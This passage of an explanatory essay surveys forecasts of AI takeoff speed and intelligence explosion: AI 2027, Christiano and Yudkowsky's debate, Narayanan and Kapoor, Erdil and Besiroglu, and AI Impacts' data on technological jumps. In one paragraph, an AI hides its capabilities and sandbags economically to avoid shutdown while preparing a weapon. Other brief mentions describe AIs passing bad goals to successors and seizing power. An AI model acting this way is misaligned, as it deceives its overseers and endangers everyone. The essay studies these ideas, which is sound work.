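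Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that he and his coauthors had tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on a few months being enough, but couldn't find one with realistic geopolitics. He said they chose what they thought most likely for the main events, such as when AI automates research, and then added details that were individually improbable. For example, they gave the particular goals they chose for the AI perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. The title caused some confusion because 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but their median estimates were later.

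*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), written by members of the project, estimates that AI has so far progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They think they were right about coding automation in early 2026 but wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects by the middle of the year. The speed-up of research, the measure closest to the feedback loop, has lagged well behind the others, partly because the team has lowered its estimate of where it started. This is a decent record for such a detailed forecast, but it mostly tests the period before the explosion. When the scenario was published, the team wrote that its predictions up to the end of 2026 were much better grounded than the later ones.

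Chan and colleagues worry about many of the same things, though they don't give a timetable or tell a story. Dangerous uses of AI could spread faster than defenses against them. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture each dose of vaccine and give it to a patient. People who no longer do the research could lose the skills needed to spot problems in it, and an AI with bad goals could pass them on to its successors. A company or government might also turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one, because checks on power fail if one group can vastly outthink everyone else. Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research and to develop ways to slow it down.

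Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", but the participants differed on how fast or important it would be.

### Where the data would come from

Chan and colleagues list at least four things that could slow the loop. New ideas may become too hard to find, experiments need computing power and training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time. They think the loop could overcome all of these but describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed.

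According to the paper's forecast, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Examples people write for the models also become less useful as AI improves, because people can't easily demonstrate superhuman skill.

In mathematics and programming, developers have a model try many solutions, check them by computer, and train the model on the ones that worked. *AI 2027* describes a more general version called iterated distillation and amplification. The fictional company OpenBrain lets a model think for a long time, or runs many copies at once, and keeps only the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly, and repeats the process. AlphaGo learned this way, but the rules of Go determine who won, and many other tasks have no such clear test of success.

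AI research is fairly well suited to this kind of learning, since an AI can change a training method, run a test and see whether the model improves. Biology is less suited to it because many answers have to come from slow, expensive experiments on living things. Lack of data might therefore make an explosion uneven without preventing it. AI could become superhuman at AI research, mathematics and hacking long before it was much better than people at developing drugs. Chan and colleagues note that this would give society more time to respond, though superhuman hacking would be dangerous by itself.

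Even within AI research, some skills are hard to test, such as research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. It may take months to learn whether a choice was good, and there are few examples to learn from. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, suggest exercises such as having an AI predict an experiment's result before it runs, or having an AI whose knowledge stops six months ago guess which research ideas have succeeded since then. They give a 15 percent chance that the first AI to code better than anyone will already be about as good as the best researchers, and a 30 percent chance that getting from that level of coding to that level of research will require new science, which could take human researchers between 2 and 15 years.

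Some signs now suggest that research taste is less of an obstacle than they feared. The 2026 update cites preliminary results in which Opus 5, a recent Claude model, matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers, though these are the tasks on which AI should do best. Lifland still suspects that data will be more of a bottleneck than the project's model assumes, and that accounting for it would make his forecasts slightly later.

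### The work that AI can't speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work 30 times faster but can't help with the other ten. The 90 days shrink to three, so the project takes 13 days, which is about 7.7 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so the speed-up can never be more than tenfold.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI does that share 30 times faster | Maximum speed-up, however fast the AI |
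|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9× | 2× |
| 90% | 7.7× | 10× |
| 99% | 23× | 100× |
| 100% | 30× | No maximum |

The example assumes that the remaining ten days can't be shortened. Forethought points out that people who no longer have to write code could spend all their time on the tasks AI can't do. A larger group might finish in five days if the work is analyzing results, but extra people won't help if the ten days are spent waiting for an experiment.

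Kokotajlo and Lifland use similar reasoning for their superhuman coder. They think it would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster, because people would still have to decide what to test and wait for the results. In the example above, research would speed up fivefold if coding had taken about 80 percent of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland got their figure differently, by guessing how much a company would gain from abundant code. For example, it could put all its chips on the most promising project without leaving them idle while someone programmed, or catch bugs before they ruined an experiment. They multiplied these guesses to get 5.8 and rounded down to five.

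The same method gave a much stranger result for an AI that could do every part of the research. Multiplying the separate gains produced a 417-fold speed-up, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high. They chose 25 instead, based largely on small surveys of AI researchers, one of which asked eight people how much faster their company would work if everyone were as good as its best employee. Both authors acknowledge that the forecast relies on intuition, and we can't learn much about the speed of an intelligence explosion from a method that can give either 25 or 417.

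A tenfold limit would still allow a year of research to be done in about five weeks. The limit also rises as AI learns to do more, so progress depends on how quickly AI takes over the last few tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors in which research can accelerate explosively despite such bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. That model includes automated hardware research as well as software, so it doesn't show that software alone would be enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate, or on how much they would slow the rest.

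## The case for fast but gradual change

Christiano, who took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will probably become overwhelmingly powerful. They disagree about the years just before that, which Yudkowsky expects to look fairly ordinary. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that slightly worse AI would come first and would itself have very large effects. A superintelligence would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, where rivals and governments had powerful AI of their own.

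### Why the weaker version would come first

The argument depends on competition for profit. Suppose a company could take over the world with an AI that cost $10 billion to train. Christiano reasons that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have made a fortune by spending half as much on an AI that merely transformed the world. Six months before that, a still weaker AI would have been worth building, and so on back to the products on sale today. If enough companies are looking for these profits, they make each improvement as soon as it is profitable, so no single team can get far ahead in one sudden jump.

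*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a company that keeps improving its products but has never set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales jump overnight from almost nothing to millions of units. A jump like that requires years of neglect, which Christiano doesn't expect from AI companies.

Christiano explains past jumps in AI in the same way. He thinks AlphaGo broke the earlier trend in computer Go because too few people had cared enough to make the smaller advances that would have led up to it. He expected fewer such surprises once investors put hundreds of billions of dollars or more into AI. Yudkowsky was mildly skeptical that so much money would come, because he thought regulation would keep the most valuable products off the market. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers,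 so the conditions under which Christiano expected smooth progress now largely exist.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. If a breakthrough takes 1,000 hours of human work today, AI might cut this to 500 hours, later to ten, and eventually to a few seconds. The last step to zero would then change little. Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre AI might come only a month before the great one, or even an hour. But programmers have used AI to help build AI since at least 2021, when OpenAI released its coding model Codex, so the mediocre stage has lasted about five years so far.

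### How fast "slow" is

Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff uses world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. He predicts that output will double over some four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. The four years have to end before the one year starts, because output would automatically double over any four-year period that included the one-year doubling.

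| Time to double | Growth per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% | World economy today |
| 14 years | 5% | World economy from 1950 to 1973 |
| 7 years | 10% | China from about 1980 to 2010 |
| 4 years | 19% | Christiano's "slow" takeoff |
| 1 year | 100% | The explosive growth that would follow |

The world economy has never grown at anything like 19 percent a year. At that rate, the first year's increase alone would be larger than China's entire annual output. Christiano calls this slow only by comparison with a takeoff in which growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period at 30 percent in between. Yudkowsky thinks growth will stay at around 5 percent until an AI kills everyone, so he doesn't expect that jump either.

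Christiano also says a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect sooner. This is true if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, since weaker AI would already have changed a lot by then. Yudkowsky objects that the date isn't fixed, and that people who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later.

The sooner takeoff comes, the harder it is for it to count as slow by Christiano's definition. World output grew by about 3 percent a year in 2025 and 2026. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2029, a slow takeoff would require output to have doubled since January 2025, which would take average growth of 37 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. Anyone who expects explosive growth that soon should probably expect a fast takeoff by this definition, even if AI's abilities improve smoothly.

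Christiano later suggested using the yearly revenue of general-purpose AI systems as an earlier source of evidence. If takeoff is gradual, revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars before growth becomes explosive. If takeoff is sudden, revenue beforehand might peak anywhere from $10 million, perhaps the earnings of a ten-person team, to $10 trillion. That range covers six tenfold steps. If each step is an equally likely stopping point, every step that revenue passes is evidence for a gradual takeoff.

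OpenAI alone passed $10 billion a year in revenue in June 2025, completing three of the six steps. On these assumptions, AI had only a 50 percent chance of getting that far if takeoff was going to be sudden, but was certain to if it was going to be gradual. Someone who started with Christiano's one in three chance of a fast takeoff would therefore lower it to one in five.

Byrnes rejected this calculation. He expects a sudden takeoff from a different kind of algorithm, and he said that no forecast of language models' earnings follows from this belief, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium decays. The translation industry is worth about $60 billion a year, so anyone could have guessed that AI would earn a few billion. Christiano replied that Byrnes must still think language models will stop short of transforming the world, and asked at what level they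 would stop. Byrnes is right that the first few billion dollars are weak evidence. But if revenue keeps rising into the trillions, it will be much harder to argue that today's AI won't transform the world.

### Whether outsiders would see it coming

The case for gradual change depends on several companies staying close in capability, so that a rival soon closes any gap. The faster progress is, the larger the gap that a given lead in time creates. If capability doubles once a year, a company that is ten weeks ahead has systems about 14 percent more capable than its nearest rival's. If capability doubles every five weeks, the same lead makes them four times as capable.

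Companies would also have to sell what they build, because they need the money to buy more chips. A company with a limited number of chips can use them to rent out its AI or to put the AI to work on research. Renting it out is the obvious choice while the AI adds little to research. But if the AI could do a year's research in five weeks, the company might do better to keep it, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the related point that holding systems back can make progress look more abrupt to the public, because someone else may release something similar later.

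Even if companies tried to sell everything, Yudkowsky doubts that output would rise first. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and testing and approval take up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost none. An AI that could build houses would still need permission to build them. An AI seizing power wouldn't wait for permission, so Yudkowsky thinks growth could stay on trend until that happened.

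The AI might also hide what it can do. Suppose its IQ, however measured, were 200 and doubled every six months, and it needed 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If it expected people to shut it down once they understood the danger, its best plan would be to seem harmless for a year, adding less to the economy than it could.

Yudkowsky also argues that an invention with 95 percent of the necessary ideas has far less than 95 percent of the effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He accepts that an industry as a whole may earn money on the way to its biggest invention. Since 2021, chatbots and coding tools have become large businesses without much regulatory approval, which suggests that he overestimated regulation as an obstacle. But their revenue is very small compared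 with a world economy of more than $100 trillion, so their success doesn't show that AI would double output before it became dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because both expected the near future to follow existing trends. They eventually settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance, while Christiano's first answer was under 4 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That counts only slightly in Yudkowsky's favor, because it isn't clear how relevant a mathematics contest is to the speed of takeoff.

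### AI as a normal technology

Christiano expects delays in adoption to shrink as AI gets more powerful. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect these delays to last for decades however capable AI becomes. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as electricity and other powerful technologies have.

They divide this process into four stages. In software engineering, researchers improve the models, companies turn the models into products such as coding agents, programmers learn to use those products, and finally organizations restructure around the technology. Companies might, for example, write custom programs for each team instead of buying the same one as everybody else. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades, and that even software engineering has barely started on it.

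The precedent is the electric motor. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan described how factory owners first tried to replace their steam engines with electric power without changing anything else. This didn't help much. The large gains came when they realized electricity could carry power wherever it was needed, and rebuilt their factories around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new ways to train, hire and manage workers.

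Narayanan also thinks that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, don't measure much of what makes a worker useful. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always get the same seven out of ten tasks right, or it might fail at random on any of the ten. A business could safely give the predictable agent those seven tasks, but the unpredictable one would finish a ten-step job without a mistake only about 3 percent of the time. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

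Even a reliable agent may not speed up a whole job much. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. Engineers also have to decide what to build, connect it to customers' systems and take responsibility for the result. If AI did all the coding and debugging instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish their work 1.5 times as fast.

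He takes recursive self-improvement seriously but isn't very worried about it. A company could claim to have achieved it if its AI tried many small design changes and kept the ones that worked. That is very different from replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world whose ideas go into AI. He expects near-term self-improvement to help mainly with things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity. Even a superintelligence that invented a cancer drug would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

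The claim has become narrower, though. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argued that the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause.

The framework is also weakest inside an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come from deployment rather than development, which gives society many chances to intervene. But most of those chances disappear if a company uses a new model only for its own research, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay an intelligence explosion. For safety, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the separate claim that keeping AI under control isn't especially hard, even if its goals are wrong.

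They also predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions now look doubtful. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between the ten best AI forecasters and ten professionals, who had been 20 points ahead in spring 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI has only drawn level in forecasting, and giving to charity isn't quite the same as acting against one's own interests, but people's advantage over AI has shrunk quickly.

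None of this shows that adoption will be fast. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that neither disappointing models nor breakthroughs should change anyone's mind about their argument, because it is about what happens after someone builds a capable model. Their position is consistent, but it means that most AI news is no test of their main claim.

### Growth through broad automation

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also expect AI to spread through the whole economy, but they think this could cause explosive growth. They worked together at Epoch AI, and in 2025 they helped found Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI meant to do ordinary jobs. Their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, considers whether AI could raise economic growth to about 30 percent a year.

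AI could speed up economic growth by removing the shortage of workers. An economy that doubles its machines without doubling its workers gets less than twice the output, and it takes about twenty years to raise a new worker. If AI and robots could do people's jobs, companies could manufacture workers too. Suppose $100,000 of chips and robots did $60,000 worth of work a year after running costs, and the owner spent half of that on more chips and robots. The automated workforce would grow by 30 percent a year and double in a little over two and a half years, even if the technology didn't improve.

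This kind of growth needs power plants, chip factories and robots, so it would be hard to hide. It would also involve thousands of suppliers, which would make it less likely that one laboratory could get far ahead alone.

In 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett, another founder of Mechanize, argued that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation of this kind, not automated research. They calculated that spending on research and development explains only about a fifth of the growth in American output per worker since 1988, while extra equipment and other capital explain about half. They also expect that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, it will be able to do most other jobs, because research requires many different skills.

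Past growth is a poor guide to what would happen if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold, since nothing like that has ever happened. A company could also become dangerous without adding much to economic output, for example by using AI to develop weapons or break into computer networks. The order in which work has been automated so far fits poorly with Erdil and Barnett's view, since AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies while many other jobs have changed much less. But coding is only part of AI research, and the rest may be as hard to automate as Erdil and Barnett expect.

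### What to expect from 2026 to 2028

Narayanan and Kapoor have said they expect the world in 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". The rest of this table follows from their arguments, not from published forecasts.

| Position | Expected by the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI revenue keeps multiplying, and several companies sell similar systems | One company suddenly reveals a system far beyond anything its rivals have |
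| Narayanan and Kapoor | Models improve quickly, but employment and economic growth stay near their earlier trends | AI takes over whole professions within a year or two of becoming able to do the work |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Investment in chips and power keeps climbing, and AI takes on work in many industries | AI research speeds up enormously while most other work hardly changes |

Christiano's position doesn't require a four-year doubling to finish, or even start, by 2028 unless explosive growth is close. Revenue also still has to grow a great deal. A business that earns $10 billion a year and triples its revenue annually reaches $270 billion after three years, but it needs more than six to reach $10 trillion.

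Ordinary economic growth through 2028 would best fit Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but would also fit Yudkowsky's, since he expects nothing unusual in the growth figures until it is too late. To tell the two positions apart, someone would have to measure how much AI is speeding up research inside the companies that build it.

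## How often technology, and AI in particular, has improved in jumps

People who expect a sudden breakthrough in AI and people who expect gradual change both cite the history of technology. The rarer large jumps have been in other fields, the stronger the separate arguments for Yudkowsky's scenario need to be. The most thorough attempt to count these jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020.

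### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved in jumps. Many came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to a bounty, and the researchers found others by searching Google Images for graphs that showed abrupt changes (AI Impacts, 2019). They eventually studied 38 trends in 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the price of books and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

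To measure a jump, AI Impacts compared each new record with the rate of progress before it. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units and had been gaining two units a year, and five years later someone reached 800. At the old rate the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, but they took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. A jump counted as robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new record fell well outside it.

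*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress across 38 trends, but only 20 of those jumps were robust. It also describes the ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a century's progress.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
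| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
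| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and on average such jumps supplied 14 percent of a trend's total progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It treats the figures as a loose upper bound. Some error also pushes them down, because the researchers followed certain trends for only a short time and didn't finish investigating about fifty suggestions. Grace thought the data unreliable in places but would have been surprised if more work had changed the list of ten by more than about three.

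It is unclear whether to apply these numbers to AI by year or by record. The average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1 percent over a decade. But AI Impacts also found that 1.4 percent of new data points were jumps of this kind. If someone breaks the record on an AI measure every ten weeks, there are about 50 new records in a decade, and 50 independent chances of 1.4 percent give roughly even odds of at least one jump. The yearly rate is probably too low for a field that makes so many attempts, but the rate per record is probably too high, because records broken that often tend to be broken by small amounts.

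In an earlier page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts judged the default chance of any particular jump to be quite low. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) It also found the arguments that AGI would be an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so". At the time it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. By 2020 Grace had concluded that such jumps were more common than she used to think, "though still not that common".

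### What the large jumps had in common

Nuclear weapons caused the largest jump of the ten. Over about a thousand years, people had raised the power of explosives from around half that of TNT, pound for pound, to around twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace notes several possible explanations. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. By the time they realized a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so a bomb with slightly too little doesn't work at all.

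AI might share some of these features. Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm would be a new phenomenon that people understood late, and Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement has a critical threshold. But AI funding has grown over many years, so a sudden increase in spending is less likely to cause a jump than it was in 1942.

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The accepted theory of 1957 seemed to rule out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature. Another, found in 1987, worked above 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125. The record had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump, and it rose by 5.7 a year afterwards. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with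 a jump. She thinks the connection needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

Four of the ten large jumps were in speed across the Atlantic, and two of those happened when a faster kind of craft first had the range to cross. The first airplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but could fly only a few hundred feet. For 16 years airplanes steadily gained speed and range without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. When one could make the crossing in 1919, it went about four times as fast as the best liner. In 1957 missiles gained the range to cross and were much faster than airplanes. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted this second jump, because a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to get that far.

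A similar jump could happen if AI systems got steadily better at research but couldn't do a whole project alone. Companies would get only part of the benefit until the systems could do the last few tasks, and by then the systems might already be much faster than people at everything else. As with rockets, outsiders could predict the jump only if they were tracking the right abilities.

Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product than in other measures. Trends in features such as the size of ships or the span of bridges averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress each, while other trends averaged 0.7. The Paris Gun shot about 25 times as high as any earlier gun that AI Impacts knew of, but it carried a small payload and couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, but its owners never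 filled its holds. People can often greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others, which suggests that a jump on one AI test is weaker evidence than a jump in AI's overall usefulness.

The *Great Eastern* also shows that the size of a jump depends on the curve the researchers drew. Warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. If AI progress is already speeding up, a new model can likewise be far above a straight trend line but close to an accelerating one.

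AI Impacts looked at two trends in AI and found no jump equal to ten years of progress in either. Chess programs improved so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stood out. The other trend was the error rate in an annual image recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet's win led much of the field to switch to neural networks, and nearly everything in modern AI followed from that switch. But AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, which was only two years old. A turning point can therefore be hard to find in the measures people were tracking at the time.

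### When experts are surprised

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for AGI* argues, without relying on the shape of any trend, that even the people closest to a breakthrough often think it is decades away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi thought there was only about a 10 percent chance that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he led the experiment that produced one.

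The best-known example involves Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the newspaper. By his own account, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction within days, while waiting to cross a street.

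The essay's title refers to a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke was let into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of those who sat alone reported it, compared with only a tenth of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm helps because it lets everyone know that leaving is socially acceptable. He expects no such signal for AI, because after each new result respectable people will still be able to say that artificial general intelligence is far off. He concludes that waiting for experts to agree means waiting too long.

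But experts' surprise is an unreliable guide to whether a jump occurred. The transatlantic flight of 1919 was 351 years ahead of the earlier trend, yet a newspaper had offered a prize for it before the war and several teams were racing to win. AlexNet surprised many computer scientists but wasn't much of a jump. Even Szilard's idea didn't change what anyone could do in 1933. Chemists discovered fission five years later, and the bomb took nearly seven more. When something an expert called impossible happens, it shows that the forecast was bad, but not necessarily that progress was sudden.

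The examples also leave out the occasions when experts were too optimistic. AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s repeatedly predicted human-level machines within a generation. So the record supports wide uncertainty more than it supports an early or abrupt arrival. Yudkowsky's essay is still relevant to a fast takeoff, because the small-group scenario assumes that outsiders notice or act too late. If specialists misjudge how close they are, a government could be unprepared even if progress is smooth.

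### Smooth averages and sudden skills

People who expect AI to improve gradually and people who expect jumps can both cite language models, because the models' average performance improves smoothly while some of their skills seem to appear suddenly.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss measures how badly it predicts a text, and is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. As developers use more compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve that they can predict. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

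A model's average error at predicting text can fall smoothly even if its individual skills arrive suddenly. Predicting text takes many small skills, such as closing a bracket, remembering a character's name or adding two numbers. If a model picked up 10,000 equally important skills, each in an instant but at a different point in training, each would account for only a ten-thousandth of the total improvement. The curve would look smooth, and nobody could tell from it when a given skill would arrive.

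*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, lists dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, small versions of GPT-3 almost always got three-digit addition wrong, while the largest usually got it right. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This was worrying for safety because a dangerous skill might appear in the same way.

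The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo published *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on one large set of tasks appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for each correct digit in a sum, the improvement was gradual instead of sudden.

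Arithmetic shows how all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump. Suppose a task succeeds only if every step is right, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A small improvement in a model's success rate on each step, from 90 to 99 percent, raises its chance of finishing a 50-step task more than a hundredfold.

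Later work found that the way tests are scored explains only part of these jumps. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes by their loss. On several tests, the models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scores gave partial credit. A small model trained on a lot of data and a large one trained on less began to improve at about the same loss. In the same year Charlie Snell and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on one task at a time, which made the ability appear earlier. They used this to predict when the ability would appear in models without the extra training, in some cases models trained with up to four times as much compute.

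Researchers can now explain some sudden skills afterwards and predict a few of them slightly ahead of time. This helps, but the warning is short because an AI company can quadruple its compute quickly. Whether a jump is a mirage also depends on what the skill is for. Partial credit makes sense for a sum with one wrong digit, but an all-or-nothing score is right for someone guarding a bank's computers, because they need to know whether a program can break in.

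### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute to a fixed design. Developers also improve the design, and common estimates treat this progress as steady too. One widely used estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the sources of this reduction.

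In one study, researchers removed the improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including a completely new architecture, together gave a factor of only about eight at that scale. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test still left the total under 100.

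Most of the missing gain depended on the amount of compute. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary. The transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. In the experiments, a transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of loss, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these results to the training runs of 2017 gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage in compute. At the scale of 2023, even an early transformer with an inefficient balance of model size and data would have had a 352-fold advantage.

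The other change that mattered more at large scale was correcting the balance between model size and training data. OpenAI researchers advised developers in 2020 to spend most of any additional compute on bigger models, but a DeepMind team found in 2022 that training data should grow just as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction gave another 3.7-fold gain by 2023. All the remaining changes gave a 2.6-fold gain, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide them is by their logarithms, which attributes 88 percent of the total to the two large changes.

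Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has been "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". The size of the transformer's jump depends on the rate we compare it with. The total improvement they estimate averages about 2.1-fold a year, and at that rate the transformer's 77-fold gain equals about six years of progress. But that average includes the transformer itself. Without the two large changes, efficiency improved by only about 9 percent a year, and the same gain equals 50 years of progress. This rough calculation suggests that the transformer, the most important idea in modern AI, was a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard.

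The transformer didn't look like a jump to most people in 2017, partly because nobody was yet training language models large enough to get the full benefit. The gains arrived over the following years as companies built bigger clusters. This history doesn't fully fit either side of the takeoff debate. A single idea accounted for most of the progress, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the progress was gradual, and everyone could use the idea because Google had published it.

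A similar idea found today might have a different outcome, because the overhang in chips would let a developer run it at full scale within months. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that such an idea may look unimpressive in a small test, or even make small models worse, so a researcher with a few chips could discard it without learning how well it works at scale. This counts against Byrnes's picture of a breakthrough on a handful of chips and fits better with a jump inside a company that can run large experiments, though Byrnes's algorithm might behave quite differently from a language model.

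The experiments have serious limits. The largest model had about 29 million weights, and leading models have many thousands of times more. The figures for 2023 therefore come from extending a line across roughly six powers of ten. The factor of 3,360 is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data or many small improvements might explain the difference. The work stops in 2023, before developers began to get large gains by training models to reason at length.

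### DeepSeek's R1

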